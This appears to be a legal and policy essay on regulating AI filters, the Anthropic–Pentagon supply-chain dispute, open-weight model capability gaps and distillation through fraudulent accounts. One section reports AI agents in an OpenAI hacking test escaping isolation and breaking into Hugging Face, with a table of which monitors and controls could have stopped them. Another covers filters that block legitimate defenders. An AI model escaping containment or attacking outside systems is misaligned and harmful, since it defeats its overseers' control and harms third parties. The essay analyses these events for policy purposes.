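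It is also unclear how much weapons information falls outside the First Amendment. A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends the information to be used for a violent crime or knows that the recipient intends this. A model provider rarely knows what an anonymous user intends. General technical information shared without that knowledge is often protected, and a court might well apply strict scrutiny to a law that suppressed it.

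The second mandate is much easier to judge, because *Moody* holds that a government may not interfere with private speakers to improve the ideological balance of public debate. An American version of China's rule that chatbots must uphold official values would fail for that reason, and so would a law requiring models to criticise those values. When the government buys a model for its own use, it can decide what an agency's chatbot should say, but it generally can't use the contract to control what the supplier says to everyone else.

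Identification rules can discourage people from speaking or asking questions, even though they restrict no particular message. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court protected a woman's right to hand out unsigned leaflets about a school tax. The card in *Lamont* was unlawful partly because people might be afraid to request propaganda under their own names. A passport check for every chatbot user would deter some people from asking about an illness or a criminal charge. A company that rents thousands of chips has a much weaker claim to anonymity, so customer checks above a compute threshold look fairly likely to survive a constitutional challenge.

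### When a company's scan becomes a government search

The Fourth Amendment can apply when the government makes a company search its own systems, but not when the company does so for its own reasons. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules required railways to test crews for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents and allowed tests in some other situations. The Supreme Court treated both as government searches, including the optional tests, because officials had removed legal obstacles to them and made clear that they wanted the results. A law ordering providers to scan every prompt would easily meet that standard, and strong official encouragement might too.

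*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) shows that constitutional problems can arise even when a company scans voluntarily. AOL's software matched one image attached to a customer's email with a known abuse image, and AOL forwarded the email to the clearing house NCMEC. An analyst there opened the message and all four attachments. In an opinion by Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, the appeals court held that NCMEC was a government body or at least acted as the government's agent. NCMEC had searched the email without a warrant and looked at more of it than AOL had. The customer's conviction survived because the courts found that the investigators had acted in good faith.

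The reporting statute avoids a larger version of this problem by leaving companies free not to search. If Congress required companies to search, defendants could ask judges to exclude the resulting evidence, and prosecutors might lose cases they win today. A weapons filter that only blocks requests would put fewer prosecutions at risk, but it would still examine everyone's prompts, so the government would have to show that the search was reasonable.

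In *Skinner*, the Court upheld warrantless drug and alcohol tests of railway workers because their purpose was safety rather than prosecution. But in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), it rejected a public hospital's programme of testing pregnant patients for cocaine and giving the results to police. Requiring a provider only to block dangerous answers resembles the railway tests, while requiring it to send every flagged prompt to the police looks much more like the hospital's programme.

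The government could also compare a filter to a drug-sniffing dog. The Supreme Court has held that a sniff during a lawful traffic stop is not a search, because it reveals only the presence of something illegal. The comparison suits a filter that matches files against known abuse images reasonably well, but not a classifier whose alarms are mostly false, at least once an employee reads the flagged conversations and learns about people's lawful research and private worries.

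### Prompts and usage records in the company's hands

In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a customer has no Fourth Amendment claim over a bank's records of his account, because he had given the information to the bank. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) extended this third-party rule to the telephone numbers a person dials. If the rule also covered prompts that a company already holds, police could get a year of someone's chatbot conversations without a warrant, unless a statute prevented it.

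Later cases make that less likely. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), an appeals court required a warrant for the contents of emails, even though the email company could read them. The Supreme Court limited the rule itself in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which concerned phone companies' records of a suspect's movements. The Court required a warrant because the records were so revealing and people can hardly avoid creating them.

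Prompts can be at least as revealing as emails, and *Warshak* seems the best comparison because people use chatbots for the kind of private writing that the Fourth Amendment has long protected on paper. The best argument against protecting prompts is that the model provider's own system is the recipient, whereas an email company carries a message to someone else. Privacy terms that allow human review may also count against the user. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York, Jed Rakoff, held in *United States v. Heppner* that a defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged, partly because Anthropic's terms allowed it to disclose them. Prosecutors will probably cite that ruling, although it concerned lawyer-client confidentiality rather than searches.

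Cloud usage data is closer to the bank records in *Miller*. Chip-hours, payment details and the names of a company's owners reveal little about anyone's private life, and the provider creates most of these records to run its business. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Court upheld the main requirements that banks keep records and report large transactions. Similar requirements for cloud providers would probably survive, though they would be harder to justify if the reports included customers' code or training data.

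The provider has rights too. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck this requirement down because hotel owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty. A law that lets officials demand a cloud provider's customer logs should therefore give the provider that chance, except in an emergency.

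### Pressure without an order

The government can restrict speech without passing a law by threatening a company into doing it. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook its unrelated breaches of insurance law if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that such conduct, if proved, would violate the First Amendment. Officials may criticise and persuade, but they may not threaten a company in order to suppress someone's views. To distinguish persuasion from threats, judges consider the official's tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

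The White House's request that OpenAI delay GPT-5.6 has some of these features. The order against Anthropic had already made the government's power over OpenAI plain. But the request lacks a view that officials wanted to suppress, since their stated concern was hacking. *Vullo* would apply much more clearly if an official told a provider to stop its model from making certain claims about an election and hinted at an export letter if the provider refused.

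Users would struggle to bring such a case themselves. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the plaintiffs alleged that officials had pushed social networks to remove their posts. The Court held that they lacked standing because they could not show that this pressure, rather than the networks' own policies, had caused the removals. A chatbot user would find this even harder to show, because users cannot tell from a refusal who wanted it.

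### The supply-chain risk litigation

In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the government wanted a provider to remove limits on its model's use rather than add them. In autumn 2025, the Defense Department asked Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it did not, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

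Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on 26 February, and the president and Hegseth announced their measures the next day. Hegseth eventually used two statutes, one on defence procurement (10 U.S.C. 3252) and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, or FASCSA (41 U.S.C. 4713). Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains that Anthropic had to sue in two courts because only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review FASCSA designations. Free speech groups with different politics, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute, supported the company by joining the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026).

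#### The ruling in California

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. To prove retaliation, the company had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. Judge Rita Lin found that motive in a Pentagon memo, which said that Anthropic's risk level had risen because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

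The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin did not believe this. The restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for top secret work. Shortly after the designation, a senior official told the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin also cited *Vullo* in concluding that a dispute about business terms can involve speech.

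The government has more freedom to respond to speech when it acts as an employer or customer. Lin held that this did not help the government here, because Hegseth's directive barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, including private ones. A customer can stop buying from a company but has no government power to order other companies to do the same. She also found that officials should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond. The Pentagon had feared that Anthropic could switch off or alter Claude during a military operation, and Anthropic could have explained that it has no access to models once the Pentagon installs them.

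#### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's FASCSA designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, pointed out that restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, he thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage". The majority also held that the statute does not require malice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) objects that Anthropic had already resolved the problems the court cited.

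The majority agreed that Anthropic's public statements were protected speech but found "no causal connection" between them and the designation. In its view, the Pentagon acted because the company refused a contract term. The majority also excused the limited process before the designation on grounds of urgency, since war with Iran began within days of the dispute.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the statute at sabotage by foreign adversaries, not at an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

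The two courts applied different statutes, so both rulings can stand, but they disagree about why the government acted. Lin's explanation fits the evidence better, particularly the complaint about the press in the memo. The majority has a point that the quarrel began with a contract term, and a buyer need not accept a product that won't do the work the buyer wants done. That would justify ending the contract, but it is a weaker reason to label the supplier a security threat.

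Anthropic's FASCSA designation remains in force, and contractors have to treat it as binding on covered defence work (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive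 in three major cases since 2018.

#### What the rulings leave open for filters

Neither ruling settles whether a provider has a right to decide what its model refuses. Lin relied on public statements by Anthropic's executives and expressly left open the company's argument that the government had discriminated against its viewpoint. The Washington majority treated the trained refusals as a product feature. If a future court recognises a right to design a model's refusals, that right would protect providers that want to keep a safeguard as well as those that object to adding one. If no such right exists, the government has more freedom to require or forbid filters.

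In the Washington ruling, the majority read FASCSA as covering a supplier whose restrictions limit functions that the military considers necessary. A provider that installed a weapons filter because another law required it might therefore lose defence work under FASCSA. Congress could avoid this by exempting models supplied to the government, such as the less restricted Claude Gov.

### The best case for a narrow mandate

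Suppose Congress required large model providers to take reasonable measures against giving practical instructions for producing a short list of chemical and biological agents. The law would regulate a commercial service and would not cover books, lectures or scientific papers. Researchers could get fuller answers after an identity check, which would bring the law closer to *Paxton*. Providers would not have to report blocked requests to the police, which would help the law survive a Fourth Amendment challenge.

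A law requiring AI providers to block help with chemical weapons could survive even strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups training and expert advice, even for peaceful ends such as petitioning the United Nations. The Court applied a demanding standard but gave weight to the government's judgement about national security. Preventing a nerve gas attack is at least as strong a reason to restrict speech, and an AI model's answer tailored to one person's needs resembles expert advice more than a published opinion.

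The filter's accuracy would matter too. A court would be unlikely to find a law narrowly tailored if it required a filter like Anthropic's 2025 prototype, which refused almost half of ordinary traffic. The company's later filters refuse far less, so a law requiring one of those would be much easier to defend. Challengers would reply that experts can still get past such filters, so the law burdens lawful users without stopping the most dangerous people. The government would have to show that the filter at least stops many less skilled people.

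The law would also have to avoid making providers too cautious. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. Sellers would have stocked only books they had inspected, so the public would have lost lawful books as well. A provider that faces heavy fines for every dangerous answer has the same incentive to block lawful answers too. A duty to take reasonable care, combined with a limit on wrongful refusals, is therefore easier to defend than strict liability.

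### From a filter to a power over content

Even people who accept a weapons filter may fear how the government will use it next. A classifier that blocks questions about nerve agents can be retrained to block questions about a protest. Users see only a refusal and can't tell whether the provider, a regulator or an error caused it. The Center for American Progress finds it "easy to imagine" that the Trump administration would secretly demand unconstitutional content rules as a condition of releasing a model. It cites the president's order against "woke AI" and his officials' attempts to punish critics.

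That remains a fear, since no such demand has become public. The courts would probably strike down a political filter if one came before them, so secrecy is the larger problem. Pennsylvania's website blocking, which relied mostly on informal notices, shows how far officials can go before a judge reviews their actions.

The centre proposes compulsory disclosure, access to the courts, a time limit on any restriction and possibly a way for Congress to override it. Free speech law already contains similar requirements. Maryland once made cinemas submit every film to a board of censors before showing it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that the censor must bear the burden of proof and, within a short fixed period, either approve the film or go to court, where the judge must decide promptly. The *Bernstein* panel similarly objected that the encryption rules gave officials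 too much discretion and lacked firm deadlines and adequate court review.

The June 2026 export order met none of these conditions. It gave no reasons, had no end date and did not require the government to justify the order to a judge. It had to meet them only if releasing a model counts as speech, which is unsettled. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court required only clear standards and access to judicial review for permit systems that ignore the content of speech. A rule based on a model's hacking ability might qualify for that lighter treatment, but a list of forbidden subjects would not.

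Published standards would be the most effective way to keep a filter mandate from expanding to new subjects. If the statute listed the permitted targets, officials could not add a political subject without a vote in Congress. The test questions could stay partly secret if a judge or an independent body could confirm that they covered only weapons. Anthropic's proposal to make officials seek a court order before restricting a model would add a check on individual decisions.

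Time limits are useful because an agency has to justify its order again when it expires. The FRONTIER Act's limits would do this if renewal really required new evidence. A congressional override is harder to design because, under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can reverse an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. A restriction that expires unless Congress extends it would avoid this problem, since the president would need Congress's agreement to keep it.

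## What controls at these points miss, and what they cost

A judge deciding whether a filter mandate is narrowly tailored would want to know whom the filter stops and whom it burdens. Researchers have measured how quickly freely available models catch up with filtered ones, and a few companies have published figures on fraudulent accounts. There is less evidence on the burdens, and it comes mostly from individual cases.

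### How far open-weight models trail

Controls at a developer's API do not reach open-weight models, and how much this matters depends on how good those models are. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of overall ability. The gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

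*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AISI in July 2026, reports how well two Chinese open-weight models can hack. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the strongest closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. AISI also tested both models in a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far there as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

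| Published | Measure | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Epoch AI | Overall ability | About 3 months |
| May 2026, Epoch AI | Overall ability | 4 months |
| July 2026, AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| July 2026, AISI | Simulated attack on a network | Almost 7 months |
| October 2026, Epoch AI | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |

It is hard to say whether the gap is closing. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so its July result was an improvement for open models. Epoch AI's October estimate, for the newer GLM-5.3, is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the two organisations use different tests. AISI also warned that open models might not repeat the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

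When the leading models are improving fast, a model a few months behind can be much less capable. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". According to The Decoder, a later joint test by AISI and CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive hacking. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

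### What a few months buy

AISI describes the gap between closed and downloadable models as preparation time. If a closed model becomes able to find a new kind of software flaw in January, defenders with access to it have until roughly May to August to fix their systems. After that, anyone may be able to download a model that has the same ability and no working filter.

However, fixes take time to reach users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October experiment with the Firefox browser, whose developers publish security fixes before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Months of warning are therefore worth much less to a hospital that updates its computers twice a year than to a company that updates them overnight.

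The delay might help even less in biology, because a new vaccine takes longer than a software patch. The new American policy on screening DNA orders does not take full effect until October 2027. AISI's comparison covers only hacking, but if open models also trailed by six months in biology, one could match a dangerous ability of today's closed models before then.

Compute controls do little to close this gap. One person can run a large open-weight model on a server or two, which is far less compute than any threshold meant to catch training runs. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match a given level of frontier performance within a year. People who run those models on their own chips don't need a cloud provider. A government could still make hosts on its territory filter the open-weight models they serve, but that would only cover people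 who want the convenience of an API, not those willing to run the model themselves.

### Models served from China

The strongest models served from outside the United States and Europe are Chinese. They include DeepSeek's V4 models, Z.ai's GLM, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. The weights of many are public, so a user in Ohio can often choose among the developer's API in China, a copy on an American host and a private server. A filtering duty in the United States would cover only the American host.

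An attacker who uses a Chinese service gets a model that is several months behind, but an ordinary customer may hardly notice the difference. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. But the European Commission would struggle to inspect a server in China or collect a fine from a company with no European assets. It would need help from app stores or internet access providers, which can also block innocent services by mistake. The American rule on rented chips limits how much computing power Chinese companies can get abroad, but it does not affect how their models answer. China sets its own pass marks for models, but these mainly concern politics.

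American domestic policy has a similar gap. The White House's voluntary review of new models reportedly does not cover open-weight ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### False accounts and copied models

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that three Chinese developers nevertheless used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model. Anthropic attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to the company, the developers were trying to copy Claude's abilities by distillation. Much of the access came through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the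 same time. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

A larger case followed. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* describes a letter of 10 June 2026 to two senators, in which Anthropic linked almost 25,000 accounts and more than 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory. They took place between 22 April and 5 June, or over 45 days:

- 28,800,000 ÷ 25,000 ≈ 1,150 exchanges per account
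- 1,150 ÷ 45 ≈ 26 exchanges per account per day

A busy programmer could easily send that many. Customer checks that start only at high usage would therefore miss accounts like these, unless the provider noticed that thousands of them belonged together. The accounts can also be spread across several companies' clouds. Anthropic says it now looks for coordinated accounts, shares warning signs with other developers, cloud providers and authorities, and checks educational, start-up and security research accounts more strictly. Those extra checks also burden honest students and researchers.

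Anthropic made the attribution itself, and it competes with the developers it accuses. The US government has since made similar accusations. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that in September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024. The NSA calls the campaigns "industrial-scale".

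Nobody has shown publicly how much the copying helped. Anthropic says the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part" on American models, but that claim supports the export controls Anthropic campaigns for. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure the role of distillation in China's AI sector as a whole.

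Copying a model through distillation also weakens safeguards, because a model trained on another model's answers does not inherit that model's filters. It may still inherit some of the filters' effects. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 lags so far behind on hacking. If American providers' filters block answers about attacks, for instance, the copying model has fewer such answers to learn from.

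### Agents inside the developer

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, came from OpenAI's own testing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was measuring several models' hacking abilities in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The AI agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for solutions to their test. An unreleased research model carried out most of the activity. Redwood Research, which investigated the incident with the testing organisation METR, attributes roughly 5% of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also offers to customers.

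No customer filter blocked the model. OpenAI had deliberately left its classifiers off because blocking attacks would also have stopped testers from measuring how well the model could attack. The table shows which controls could have applied, based on the blog post and the technical report OpenAI published with it.

| Control | Position during the test | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identity check | Not relevant, since OpenAI was the user | None |
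| Cloud provider's usage records | Would show a known customer using chips it had paid for | Little or none |
| Classifiers that block hacking requests | Off | Would have flagged the activity, but also spoiled the measurement |
| Instructions and software used in customer products | Not in use | Cut attacks on outside systems by about 99% in later experiments |
| A second model that reviews risky actions | Not in use | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions |
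| Automatic monitoring of the agents' written reasoning | Not running on these tests | Would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach |
| Isolation from the internet | In place | Failed, because the agents found unknown flaws in a supporting service |

OpenAI ran these comparisons itself after the event, using a monitor it had improved with hindsight, so the results probably overstate how well the same controls would have worked in July. Still, monitoring looks like the most useful of these controls for dangerous tests, because it can warn staff without preventing the model from showing what it can do.

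An alert helps only if someone acts on it. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a hacking evaluation, but the person on call advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It expects staff who receive the most serious alerts to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

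OpenAI adopted those rules voluntarily. American law does little to require them, though under California's SB 53, large developers' published frameworks must address catastrophic risks from internal use. Of the two federal bills, only the FRONTIER Act clearly covers internal use.

### Blocked investigators and stored evidence

The Hugging Face incident also shows how a filter can hinder defenders. To analyse the break-in, the company's staff first sent the attackers' commands to frontier models behind commercial APIs. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

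The consultancy Forrester criticised the combination of reduced safeguards for the attacking side and restrictive ones for the defending side. Hugging Face does not say how much time it lost, and it does not treat the episode as an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. Vetted access arranged in advance might also have solved the problem. Neither option is much help to a small firm that has no spare servers and has never applied to a provider's programme.

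Running the model privately also avoided sharing the attack records, which referred to stolen credentials. If Hugging Face had used a hosted model with a 30-day retention rule, another company would have held a copy of them during the investigation.

### Lost service, compliance and competition

When a model is shut down, its provider loses revenue and its customers lose part of their own products. There is no public figure for the cost of the June 2026 shutdown, but it can be roughly estimated. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annual revenue rate at more than $65 billion by August, or about $180 million a day. If a tenth of that depended on one model and no customer accepted a substitute, an eighteen-day shutdown would cost Anthropic about $320 million. The true loss was probably smaller, because many customers could switch to an older Claude model. An app builder whose only product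 relied on the model would lose far more in proportion to its size.

Compliance also costs small companies proportionately more. Suppose filters, outside testing and audits cost $10 million a year. A company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.02% of it, while one with revenue of $100 million would spend 10%. Revenue thresholds like those in the state laws reduce this problem, but they leave smaller developers with fewer duties, no matter how capable their models are.

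No government appears to have published an estimate of what a duty to filter AI requests would cost. The nearest measured effect comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors for EU visitors in the week after the regulation took effect in 2018. They were more likely to drop small vendors, so the market became 17% more concentrated. Most of the effect had faded by the end of that year, though it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. An AI rule might have a similar effect if app builders decided the largest model providers were the safest choice.

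Customers can also leave for services with fewer controls, and lower prices already give them a reason to. AISI calculated the cost per task for two pairs of models, using tasks that both models in a pair reliably solved. It was $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These differences make it hard to tell how many customers leave because of filters or retention rules, and no published study seems to separate them from customers who leave over price. Hugging Face did switch for one task because of the filters. If a customer moves to a private server, the original provider can no longer see misuse by the customer's staff or by someone who steals the account.

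### Whether a partial barrier still helps

Supporters of controls can reply that a barrier with gaps still delays some attackers and deters others. The argument for delay is fairly strong for hacking, since several independent tests show open models months behind closed ones. But the delay helps only if the closed models' safeguards hold in the meantime. AISI's experts got past GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, so a skilled team might not have to wait for an open model. The delay matters most against attackers who could not find such a bypass themselves.

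The evidence on deterrence is weaker. After Anthropic exposed the three Chinese developers in February, it counted more exchanges from accounts linked to Alibaba in 45 days than it had attributed to all three together. If its attributions are right, publicity and bans did not discourage a large company with a commercial reason to continue. Anthropic did gain some information by catching the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. It saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

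Less organised offenders also keep using closed models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud and biological misuse. The offenders could have downloaded an open-weight model, but they used one whose provider could identify the activity, close their accounts and, in some cases, alert the authorities. The cases do not show how many others went undetected, or how many of those banned carried on with an open model.

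Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system which stops one attack can help stop millions more. A critic quoted by The Next Web says this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. That difference in speed is a good reason to restrict the newest abilities for a while, but a much weaker reason to keep blocking a task that open models can already do. GLM-5.3, for example, can turn a published Firefox fix into an attack for about $1,000. A closed model's refusal to do the same job no longer stops a determined attacker, but it still blocks security staff who want to test their own browsers and lack vetted access.
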